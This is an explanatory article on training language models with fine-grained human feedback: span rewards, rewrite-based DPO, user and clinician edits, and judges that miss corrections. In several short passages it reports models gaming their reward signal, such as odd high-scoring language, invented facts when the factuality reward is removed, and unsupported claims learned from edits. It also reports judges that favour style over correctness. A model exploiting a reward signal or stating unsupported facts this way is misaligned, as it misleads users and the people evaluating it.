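| Marked span with a reason, or a comment | A preference pair, after a model has rewritten the text | The rewrite beats the original |
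| Edit | A text to imitate, a preference pair, or a measure of how much the reviewer changed | The version with $12,000 is the text to imitate, or beats the original, or differs from it by one number |

### Separate rewards for separate errors

The reward model behind InstructGPT gives each response a single score. In 2023, Wu and colleagues tried rewarding individual passages instead. Their model used supplied texts to answer questions in a short paragraph. Workers marked three types of error in the answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for each type.

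| Reward model | Unit it scores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each clause | +1, or −1 if the clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent |
| Factuality | Each sentence | +1, or −1 if the sentence is wrong or the source texts don't support it |
| Completeness | The whole answer | A number that is higher when less information is missing |

The researchers chose clauses and sentences because workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but agreed reasonably well on whether a clause or sentence contained one. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the token at position *t* is

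$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*k* is the type of error, *j* is the number of the passage, and *T*<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup> is the position of that passage's last token. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the model receives each score *R*<sub>k</sub> where the passage ends. The weight *w*<sub>k</sub> sets how much each type of error matters. The last term compares the probability that the model now gives the token *a*<sub>t</sub>, after the text so far (*s*<sub>t</sub>), with the probability it gave before training. Subtracting this term, scaled by *β*, discourages the model from producing odd language that scores well.

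The researchers used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. If the reward models scored the briefing as a careful reviewer would, the sentence with "$20,000" would reduce the reward by 0.5 at the end of that sentence, and each clause of the slow opening would reduce it by 0.3. The missing caveat would lower only the completeness score, which is given after the last word. In ordinary preference training, all these faults would lower a single score at the end of the briefing, so training would need many more examples to identify which words caused the reduction.

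For comparison, the same workers also compared whole answers. Marking one answer took them about six minutes per question, as did comparing four. On 200 test questions, the model trained with passage rewards made fewer relevance and factual errors than the model trained on whole-answer preferences. Workers found its answers more complete for 19.5% of the questions and less complete for 9.5%. Training on whole-answer preferences made irrelevant and repetitive clauses more common than in the starting model.

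Workers who judged overall quality saw much less difference. They preferred the model trained with passage rewards on 30.5% of the questions and the other model on 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

Whole-answer preferences were also hard for a reward model to learn. The model trained on them picked the answer people preferred 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model picked correctly in 70.9% of its pairs.

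A second experiment tested the effect of location alone. The same software scored GPT-2's text for toxicity, either after every sentence or once at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.081 with scores after every sentence and 0.130 with one score at the end. Both experiments used small, old models and texts far shorter than the briefing.

Separate rewards can also work against each other. When the researchers removed the relevance reward model, answers became about three quarters longer because the language model copied large parts of the source texts for completeness. Without the factuality reward model, the language model answered directly and invented facts. When choosing the weights for the rewards, a developer therefore has to decide how much irrelevant text to accept for the sake of completeness.

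### Rewriting one disliked passage at a time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025) has a model rewrite each marked passage and uses the versions before and after as a preference pair. It does not train a reward model on the marks.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about news articles, Wikipedia pages, AI papers, and reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Llama 3.1 8B wrote two long answers to each question. In a pilot, three annotators marked what they liked and disliked and explained why in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into checkboxes, with 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "factually wrong", "too wordy" and "feels generic or incomplete".

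Four new annotators then marked both answers to a question, ticked reasons for each mark and chose the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. The spans were about 80 words long, so many covered whole paragraphs or list items.

Next, Llama rewrote each answer in steps. It received the source document and all of one annotator's marks and reasons, and was told to fix exactly one disliked span per step, from left to right, adjusting the surrounding words where needed. Software discarded sequences with larger or scattered changes, and Llama tried again. This gave 1,303 steps from 277 answers. Because each sequence followed a single annotator's marks, the researchers did not have to reconcile marks from different annotators, who rarely chose the same spans.

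Each step gives one preference pair, with the later version marked as better, though it isn't always better. If an annotator of the briefing had marked both "$20,000" and "six years", the first step would correct the saving and leave the payback period unchanged. The text would then contradict itself, yet training would treat it as better than the original, which was wrong but consistent. The paper acknowledges that intermediate versions may be worse for this reason.

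The marks are also better evidence of what readers like than of what is true. The guidelines told annotators to read the answers carefully but only to "briefly skim" the source. An annotator who skimmed the trial report would probably mark the briefing's slow opening and miss the wrong figure.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, apply it to pairs that consist of a response *y* and a user's edited version *y*′. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

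$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

*π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to response *y* after prompt *x*, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the corresponding probability from a copy of the model frozen before training. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the scale. The loss falls when the edited version becomes more probable relative to the original, compared with the frozen copy.

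That relative measure causes problems when the two versions are almost identical. Suppose two briefings differ only in the saving they report, $20,000 or $12,000. The words before the figure have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel out. At the figure, training makes $12,000 more probable and $20,000 less probable, as the reviewer would want. But training also makes the thousand identical words that follow more probable after $12,000 and less probable after $20,000. Because the two contexts are similar, these adjustments work against each other.

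The loss can then fall even if the preferred version becomes less likely. For example, training might halve the probability of the corrected briefing and cut that of the original to a tenth of its earlier value. With *β* at 0.1, the value in the span study, the number in the brackets rises from 0 to 0.16, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The probability that both versions lose goes to other texts, which no reviewer has seen and which may be nonsense.

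*DPO-Shift* (2025) describes this effect, called likelihood displacement, and reduces it by multiplying the rejected response's part of the loss by a factor between 0 and 1. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the logarithm, which becomes steeper as a probability approaches zero. The less likely the rejected response is, the more a further drop in its probability changes the loss, so lowering that probability can dominate training.

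Rewriting responses may be worth this risk because it can add good responses that the original pairs lack. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no direct way to make a good response more likely if it appears in none of the pairs. If both drafts of the briefing put the saving at $20,000, comparing them can't teach the model to write $12,000, but a rewrite adds a version with that figure.

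In the span study, training with DPO on the stepwise pairs sometimes made the model's output break down completely. The researchers therefore tried four loss functions on each type of training data and kept whichever did best on separate test prompts. DPO did best on plain comparisons, and APO-down, a method suited to pairs that differ only slightly, did best on every kind of rewritten pair.

### The gain from marks and their cost

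To compare the trained models, four people judged 263 pairs of their answers to 40 new questions, and a GPT-4 judge compared 2,898 pairs on 138 questions. The researchers turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

*R*<sub>i</sub> and *R*<sub>j</sub> are the scores of the two models.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
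|---|---|---|---|
| None, the original Llama | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites as texts to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise pairs, a subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise pairs, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

By the formula, people would prefer the model trained on all the stepwise pairs about 73% of the time over the one trained on plain comparisons, but only 53% of the time over the one trained on full rewrites. The latter difference isn't statistically significant. The size of the advantage over plain comparisons is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points from the human judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, the estimate was 207 to 291 points, but GPT-4's preferences may differ from those of human readers.

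Training the model to imitate the full rewrites did not improve it, but training it on the same rewrites paired with the originals raised its score by more than 200 points. With so few examples, the model seems to have learned from the contrast between the bad version and the better one. This is a reason for developers to save the original whenever a reviewer corrects a response.

The full procedure took annotators only 9% longer than a plain comparison (455 seconds against 419). A plain comparison yields one preference pair. The full procedure yields that pair plus one for each disliked span in the two answers, or

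$$1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4$$

pairs on average. The cost per pair is therefore about 44 seconds instead of 419, or less than a ninth.

This makes marking look more efficient than it is, because the extra pairs added little. Training on the 277 stepwise pairs in the subset worked almost as well as training on all 1,303, and the best model was not trained on the plain comparisons at all. A better measure is the gain in score for the added time. Annotators spent 9% more time, and the resulting model scored 147 to 169 points higher.

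Simpler versions of the method might work as well. Nobody has tested whether annotators could mark a single answer without comparing two, or skip the liked spans and the reasons. The gain from the first edits suggests that even one mark per answer is useful. However, the experiment covered only one small model, which also wrote all the rewrites. A leading model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the method might not improve one.

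### Learning from users' edits

Annotators cost money, but people who use a writing assistant correct its drafts for free because they need the text. Misra and colleagues point out that each edit can be used for training in three ways. The model can be trained to imitate the edited text, trained on a preference pair of the original and edited versions, or trained to reduce the amount of text users change.

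The amount of editing is the crudest of these because it is a poor guide to how serious the fault was. Correcting the saving in the briefing changes one number, whereas moving the recommendation to the top changes hundreds of words. Training a model only to reduce editing would therefore reward it more for fixing the opening than for correcting the figure.

The choice between imitation and preference pairs depends on how thoroughly the user edits. A user might correct the saving in a briefing but run out of time before adding the winter caveat. Imitation would use the whole edited text as the ideal response despite the omission, while a preference pair would indicate only that the edited version is better than the original. Misra and colleagues prove that the error remaining after imitation depends on how close the edits bring a response to what the user wants. Preference training doesn't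 have this weakness, but it needs pairs that cover a wide enough range of responses.

They tested both methods on summaries and emails with Llama 3.1 8B. Another model played users with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. "Thorough" users applied all their preferences in every edit, and "partial" users applied only some. The researchers trained separate models on each group's edits and tested all of them with thorough users. The figures show the amount of editing relative to response length, so lower is better.

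| Training signal | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitating partial edits barely helped with summaries. DPO did better with partial edits, but using it on thoroughly edited summaries left users with more to change than no training did. Combining imitation and DPO worked far better for summaries, probably because imitation directly raises the probability of the edited text, while DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the edited and original text. For emails, the combination never clearly beat DPO alone.

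The models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring the edits, so the scores don't reflect this fault. Real users would be less consistent than a model that follows a list of preferences.

### Edits that contain outside knowledge

Real reviewers may also add true information that the model could not have known, a problem that simulated users with fixed preferences don't reproduce. For example, someone at the transport office might improve the briefing by adding that the bus depot has no room for chargers, though neither the prompt nor the trial report mentions the depot. A model trained to produce the edited text from the same prompt learns to add plausible local details without evidence.

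Such additions are common in medicine. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 notes that an AI product drafted from doctor-patient conversations and clinicians then edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. Such a change can still be accurate, because the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

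These notes are private, so the researchers built a public substitute. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays from the patients' earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same patient. Training on these edits made the models' summaries cover more of what clinicians had included. On one measure of shared medical terms, the score of Google's Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.23 to 0.36 out of 1. But all three models made more claims that the patients' notes didn't support. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

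To remove the unsupported edits before training, GPT-5.5 split every revision into single changes and checked each one against the notes, and software restored the original wording where GPT-5.5 found no support. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners saw the same pattern when they compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, they found the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

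Ten cases is a small sample, and the filter makes mistakes. On one set of edits, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in 78% of cases about whether the notes supported a change. It was close to useless at separating personal style from general improvements, agreeing with experts on 13 of 25 edits. For new data, it would be simpler to ask reviewers for the source when they add a fact. An answer like "Trial report, page 12" means the model could have made the edit itself. If the answer is "I visited the depot", the developer should either leave the edit out of training or add the information to the prompt.

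### Comments from one group, edits from another

One person can comment on a response and another can revise it to address the comment, and a developer can train a model for each task. NVIDIA did this on a large scale, using a dataset from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which covers general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English.

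Three to five annotators read each response and wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful it was. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most on overall helpfulness, because an outlier had usually misunderstood something. They gave these comments to a separate group of editors, who revised the response. The researchers left out responses that most annotators had found perfect, which needed no editing, or useless, which had nothing worth keeping.

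Like majority voting, the rule for outliers can discard a comment about a real error that only one person noticed. But the researchers inspected early comments before adopting the rule, so it probably removed more mistaken comments than correct ones.

At first, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought necessary. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. This is probably because a commenter can point out a large problem without having to fix it, while an editor who accepts the comment has to do the work. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good ones lengthened them by 33, which is consistent with deleting being easier than writing.

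Wang and colleagues had these responses edited again and kept the bad edits as examples of what not to do. They had not asked editors to record which comments each good edit followed, so they had a model compare each comment with the editor's summary of changes and dropped the comments that the summary didn't cover. An interface that links each edit to a comment, as some of the review tools do with threads, would have made this inference unnecessary.

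They then trained one 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write comments and another to edit. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. The researchers suspect this happened because the model learned to imitate the human edits token by token. Most edits leave most of the text alone, so a model that copies the draft gets nearly every token right. In the briefing, where the correction changes one figure, copying the draft would match almost all of the corrected text but leave the wrong figure in place.

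To correct this, the researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either an edit that ignored the comments or an exact copy of the draft. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning exact copies.

The researchers measured the whole system on Arena Hard, an automated benchmark of difficult prompts. One round of comments and editing raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B rose from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. The comments seemed to help mainly with hard prompts. Without them, a similar editing model scored two points lower on Arena Hard but three points higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of simpler prompts.

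The best result came from generating eight responses, collecting 16 useful comments on each, and having another model select the best edited version. On 5 March 2025 this method scored 92.7, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4 and within the margin of error of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. Part of that score came from a better selection model, as the method had scored 91.0 with the earlier one. Choosing the best of 16 unedited responses, with similar compute, scored 88.5.

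In a small human test, three people judged each pair of responses. They preferred the edited response for 16 prompts and the unedited one for seven, and rated the two about the same for 21. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 roughly one time in eleven.

Finally, the researchers trained models to produce the system's final responses directly, without the separate steps. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which had written the first drafts, from 85.0 to 88.4. The corrections therefore carried over into later responses, although selecting the best of eight responses also contributed to the training data. The results don't show how well the method would work on a long report, because the original responses that people edited averaged only about 1,640 characters and the project skipped some prompts that needed more than 2,000 words.

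### Rankings, comments, sketches and edits compared

A study at Apple gave the same people four ways to record feedback and then trained a model on each. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, recruited 21 professional designers to review web pages that a model had written as code. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each method:

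- ranking, which meant choosing the better of two pages
- commenting in a text box
- sketching, which meant drawing a box or point on the page and attaching a comment to it
- editing the page in design software.

A language model turned the comments and sketches into improved pages, and each improved page formed a preference pair with the original. Six of the researchers then looked at pairs and chose the page they thought was better, without knowing which one the designer had preferred.

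| Feedback | Items recorded | Researchers agreed with the designer | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse or no change |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Slightly worse or no change |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Better, the best of the four |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better |

In the same amount of time, designers produced more than 16 times as many items by ranking as by editing, but the researchers agreed with the rankings no more often than chance. This was partly because software had already removed the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two pages with different faults. An edit addresses a specific fault in the original page, and another expert can usually see the improvement.

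Sketches are the closest match to anchored comments on a text. Comments attached to sketches were quicker to write than plain comments, averaging 42 characters instead of 87, because designers didn't have to describe where the problem was. Designers also left more comments per page when sketching (2.7 against 1.9), and these tended to be more specific. A designer might write "make this text larger" beside a sketched box, but "the screen has poor information hierarchy" in a plain comment. The language model could carry out specific requests more easily. Sketches therefore gave a better training signal through both location and more concrete wording, whose effects can't be separated in this study.

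Training on sketches also worked better than training on edits, although the edits were of higher quality. The researchers attribute this to there being nearly three times as many sketches. With more time for editing, edits might have worked better.

The same six researchers judged the trained models in 405 comparisons, without knowing which model had made which page. They later tested the reward model based on the 181 sketches with two other code-writing models and preferred the trained version of each. The trained Qwen3-Coder also beat OpenAI's GPT-5. But the judges had helped design the study, and both models came from the same Qwen family as the model whose pages the designers had reviewed. Pages are also easier to compare than reports, because a judge can see at a glance that a heading is too small but not that a figure is wrong.

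## Whether human feedback adds information the model lacks

Human feedback costs time and money, so it's worth collecting only if it contains something the model could not have worked out alone. Sceptics argue that the feedback people give in ordinary conversations rarely does:

1. Revisions that a model makes with a user's feedback score no higher than responses it writes without the feedback.
2. The automated judge that gives the scores can recognise the better response.
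3. So the feedback adds little.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

The main evidence for this view comes from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025). *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* studied two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS, people mostly tried out and compared models, while in WildChat they used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. Nobody asked users for feedback, but their follow-up messages often contained some, such as a request to label an axis the model had left blank. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

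The researchers took requests where the first response had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two new responses to each:

$$m^{\text{scratch}} = \phi(u_1) \qquad\qquad m^{\text{feedback}} = \phi(u_1, m_1, u_2)$$

Here *φ* is GPT-4o-mini, *u*₁ is the request, *m*₁ is the original response and *u*₂ is the message with the feedback. A reward model then compared the two new responses. The table shows how often it preferred the one written with feedback.

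| What the reward model saw | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the feedback | 48% | 44% |
| The request only | 19% | 9% |

The lower row is unsurprising, since a reward model that was not given the feedback had no basis for rewarding what the user had asked for. The upper row is harder to dismiss, because the reward model scored the responses written from scratch slightly higher even when it was given the feedback.

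However, only the response written with feedback started from the faulty original, and errors in earlier replies tend to carry over into later ones. The poor draft may therefore have offset some of the benefit of the feedback. This possibility doesn't help someone who needs a quick answer and could ask again, but it matters for a long document, where starting again also loses the parts that were right.

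Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to imitate the new responses and had GPT-4 score the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complicated requests. These are the scores after training on WildChat requests that had drawn negative feedback.

| Benchmark and model | Trained on responses from scratch | Trained on responses with feedback |
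|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna 7B | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral 7B | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. A model trained on one reader's objection to the slow opening of the bus briefing, for example, could learn to cut background that another reader had asked for.

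The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers found that some users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused. Training Vicuna towards praised responses and away from criticised ones lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

Some of the noise came from how the researchers collected the feedback. They used GPT-4o-mini to find messages that contained feedback, but in a check against human labels, only 61% of the messages it flagged did.

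### Better results from the same conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained a clearer benefit from WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsatisfactory responses using the users' follow-up messages, then trained it on preference pairs of the rewrite and the original. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers, considering what each user had seemed to like in earlier conversations.

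The model trained on rewrites with feedback won 52.0% of these comparisons, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites from scratch and 32.5% for the untrained model. Feedback therefore helped, but training on rewrites from scratch achieved about 70% of the same improvement over the untrained model.

The result also depended on discarding bad data. In a separate comparison, training on unfiltered rewrites gained 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 for filtered ones. The filter relied on a reward model, so an automated judge decided which human feedback was used. Ten people later preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons, but they did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch.

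A more recent method needs no rewriting. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability that a model gives to each token of a response before and after it sees the user's next message:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

*x* is the conversation up to the response, *y*<sub>i</sub> is token *i* of the response, *y*<sub><i</sub> is the response text before it, and *o* is the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words become less probable given the complaint. *A*<sub>i</sub> is then negative for those words, and training makes the model less likely to write them. When the next message has nothing to do with the response, *A*<sub>i</sub> stays close to zero and the model hardly changes.

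Training Qwen3 8B on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on a set of hard prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on randomly chosen conversations gave scores of 50.7 and 13.4. These changes are small, but copying the recorded responses can't explain them, because a smaller Qwen model got much worse when trained to imitate those responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish well-meant messages from attempts to steer a model towards harmful behaviour.

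### Judges that miss the correction

Most of these results rely on automated judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such judges are biased against feedback. To show this, they needed responses with known errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each in four different ways:

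- swap a cause and its effect
- delete a crucial detail
- replace a name or number with a plausible wrong one
- reverse a condition or other piece of logic.

The researchers generated 2,000 faulty responses. People checked 64 of them and agreed that 92% were wrong. They agreed only 59% of the time on creative writing, so the researchers left those texts out of the main results.

Gemini also wrote feedback on each error at three levels of detail. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3 8B) then revised the faulty responses with and without this feedback. Both revisions started from the same faulty text, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one by Liu and colleagues. The gains below are in percentage points relative to revision without feedback.

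| Content of the feedback | Equivalent for the bus briefing | Gain, large model | Gain, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | "The saving is $12,000, not $20,000" | 9 | 32 |
| What the problem is | "The saving looks wrong" | 6 | 17 |
| Only that something is wrong | "Wrong" | 3 | 10 |

The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback, so there was little left for feedback to improve. A reviewer who can only say that something is wrong gives a capable model very little help.

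The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro first read the feedback and decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. Then, without the feedback, it chose the better of the two revisions.

| Real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Issues resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
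| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |

When responses are compared in the usual way, revisions made with feedback again seem no better than those made without it, or worse. Some of the judge's preferences for revisions made without feedback may be reasonable, because when both revisions resolve the issue, the one made without feedback could be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue and the other had not. The judge should have chosen the revision made with feedback every time, but it did so in 34% of the 215 cases for the large model and 54% of the 274 cases for the small one.

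The judge also failed on the planted errors, where the right answer is much clearer. It chose the corrected response in 54.6% of such cases for the large model and 80.8% for the small one.

Yet the judge could recognise most of these errors. When it compared o3's original answers with the faulty versions, which differed little apart from the error, it chose the original 97–99% of the time. It gave errors too little weight when the texts also differed in other ways. A larger share of the changes in the revisions made without feedback were to tone, length and formatting, and the researchers conclude that the judge favoured these changes. This is a serious weakness for long reports, because one wrong figure is a tiny part of the text.

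Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest a further cause: models have trouble judging errors they can't fix. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge revisions by Qwen. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed both with and without feedback, but 72.2% for errors it had fixed only with feedback. The researchers speculate from this that feedback contains something absent from the model's parameters. A simpler explanation is that subtle errors are hard both to fix and to judge. Gemini also chose almost perfectly between the original and faulty answers, which suggests that it usually had the necessary knowledge.

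The failure isn't universal either. In a smaller test where GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the revisions, the judge chose the corrected response in 95.2% of cases where only feedback had led to a fix.

### How far the rebuttal goes

The results from real conversations are less reliable than those from planted errors. When people checked whether revisions had resolved the issue, they mostly agreed with the automated verdicts for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but agreed poorly for real feedback (0.24, from 63 cases). Many of the cases counted as ones where the judge should have preferred the revision made with feedback may therefore be misclassified. The true failure rates could be well below the 66% and 46% that the study implies.

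An issue counted as resolved if the revision did what the feedback asked. For planted errors, this is the same as correcting the response, but a real user can be mistaken. The revision made with the feedback was therefore almost certain to score better on this measure, whether or not it improved the text.

The researchers also removed feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a user's later request that a pasta recipe be vegan. The filter kept only 47.9% of the feedback. Filtering this way makes sense for training a general model, but it excludes many wishes that a model could not have known about, so the study may understate how much feedback helps the person who gives it.

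The rebuttal also doesn't fully account for the earlier findings. The judge in this experiment compared revisions without being given the feedback, whereas the reward model used by Liu and colleagues was given the feedback and preferred the responses with feedback only 44–48% of the time. A reward model might miss a correction even with the feedback, but this experiment didn't test that.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried using human judges on a small scale, but the judges struggled to keep track of small details in such long responses, often on topics they didn't know. The planted errors show that a judge's preference is poor evidence against feedback, but how much feedback helps in real conversations remains uncertain.

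### Models in the place of users

If a model could predict users' objections, developers would not need to collect them from people. Many experiments on revision and training already use simulated reviewers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop and dealt with the same AI agent. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

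The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to adapt without objecting. They also rated the agent more highly than people did. Revision experiments with simulated reviewers may therefore make the task look easier than it is with real reviewers. An automatic check of whether the agent had left the right entries in the company's database had little relation to what people thought of the service, so it could not replace human ratings.

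*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from having Gemini 3.1 Pro play the user at points in real WildChat conversations. Gemini tended to criticise the assistant where the real user had (an F1 score of about 79 out of 100), and its satisfaction ratings correlated moderately with the reference ratings (0.49). But Gemini had also produced the reference ratings, by inferring them from what the users wrote next, so the test partly measures how consistent Gemini's ratings are.

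People and models can also object for different reasons. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how often real and simulated users pushed back after an assistant challenged or endorsed a user's stated position. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of the positions judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Three other simulators responded to challenges much as real users did, so developers need to test each simulator.

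The real users' behaviour partly supports the sceptics, because the users' objections were weak evidence that the assistant was wrong, though they were better evidence of what the users believed.

### Feedback from people using a website

Some faults become apparent only in use. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, studied this with 200 websites that two models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling Small, had generated as imitations of real ones. Each of 24 people tried to complete a task on each of 15 sites while software recorded the screen. Afterwards they watched their recordings and wrote comments. The researchers compared four sources of feedback:

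| Source | How it worked | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | People described the problems they had met | 341 |
| Recordings of use | Gemini 3.8 watched the recordings and listed signs of confusion and faults | 585 |
| Agent using the site | A model attempted the tasks and criticised the site | 544 |
| Code review | A model read the code without running the site | 2,979 |

A coding agent repaired each site using one source at a time. The researchers then rewrote the record of how the original model had built the site, as if the repairs had been part of it from the start, and trained the model to imitate the rewritten record.

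The researchers tested the trained models on 14 new websites. An agent attempted 184 tasks on each model's sites, and six people made 400 comparisons between sites without knowing which model had built each one. The researchers converted the comparisons into Elo scores. For written comments, they reported in the text only that the scores fell between the highest and lowest, without giving exact figures.

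| Feedback used in training | Qwen, tasks completed | Inkling, tasks completed | Qwen, Elo | Inkling, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 78.8% | 1007 | 997 |
| Written comments | 86.4% | 75.5% | In between | In between |
| Recordings of use | 90.8% | 84.8% | 1014 | 1023 |
| Agent using the site | 89.7% | 82.6% | 997 | 1003 |
| Code review | 83.2% | 71.7% | 982 | 974 |

Recordings of use came first on every measure, but the 95% confidence intervals of the Elo scores overlap. Their lead over the untrained model corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons for Qwen and 54% for Inkling. Each comparison could move a score by at most four points, so the scores stay close together and may understate the real differences. Even so, Li and colleagues don't treat the order as settled.

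Feedback from the agent that used the sites worked almost as well as recordings of people, leading to two fewer completed tasks for Qwen and four fewer for Inkling. However, task completion was also measured by an agent, which may find easy what a person finds confusing. The sources also differed in the amount of feedback they provided, so the comparison doesn't isolate its quality.

Code review was the best or joint best source of feedback for repairing the existing sites, raising task completion from 94% to 97% for Qwen's and from 81% to 86% for Inkling's. But training on it produced the lowest Elo scores, so feedback that helps repair existing websites doesn't necessarily help a model learn to build new ones.

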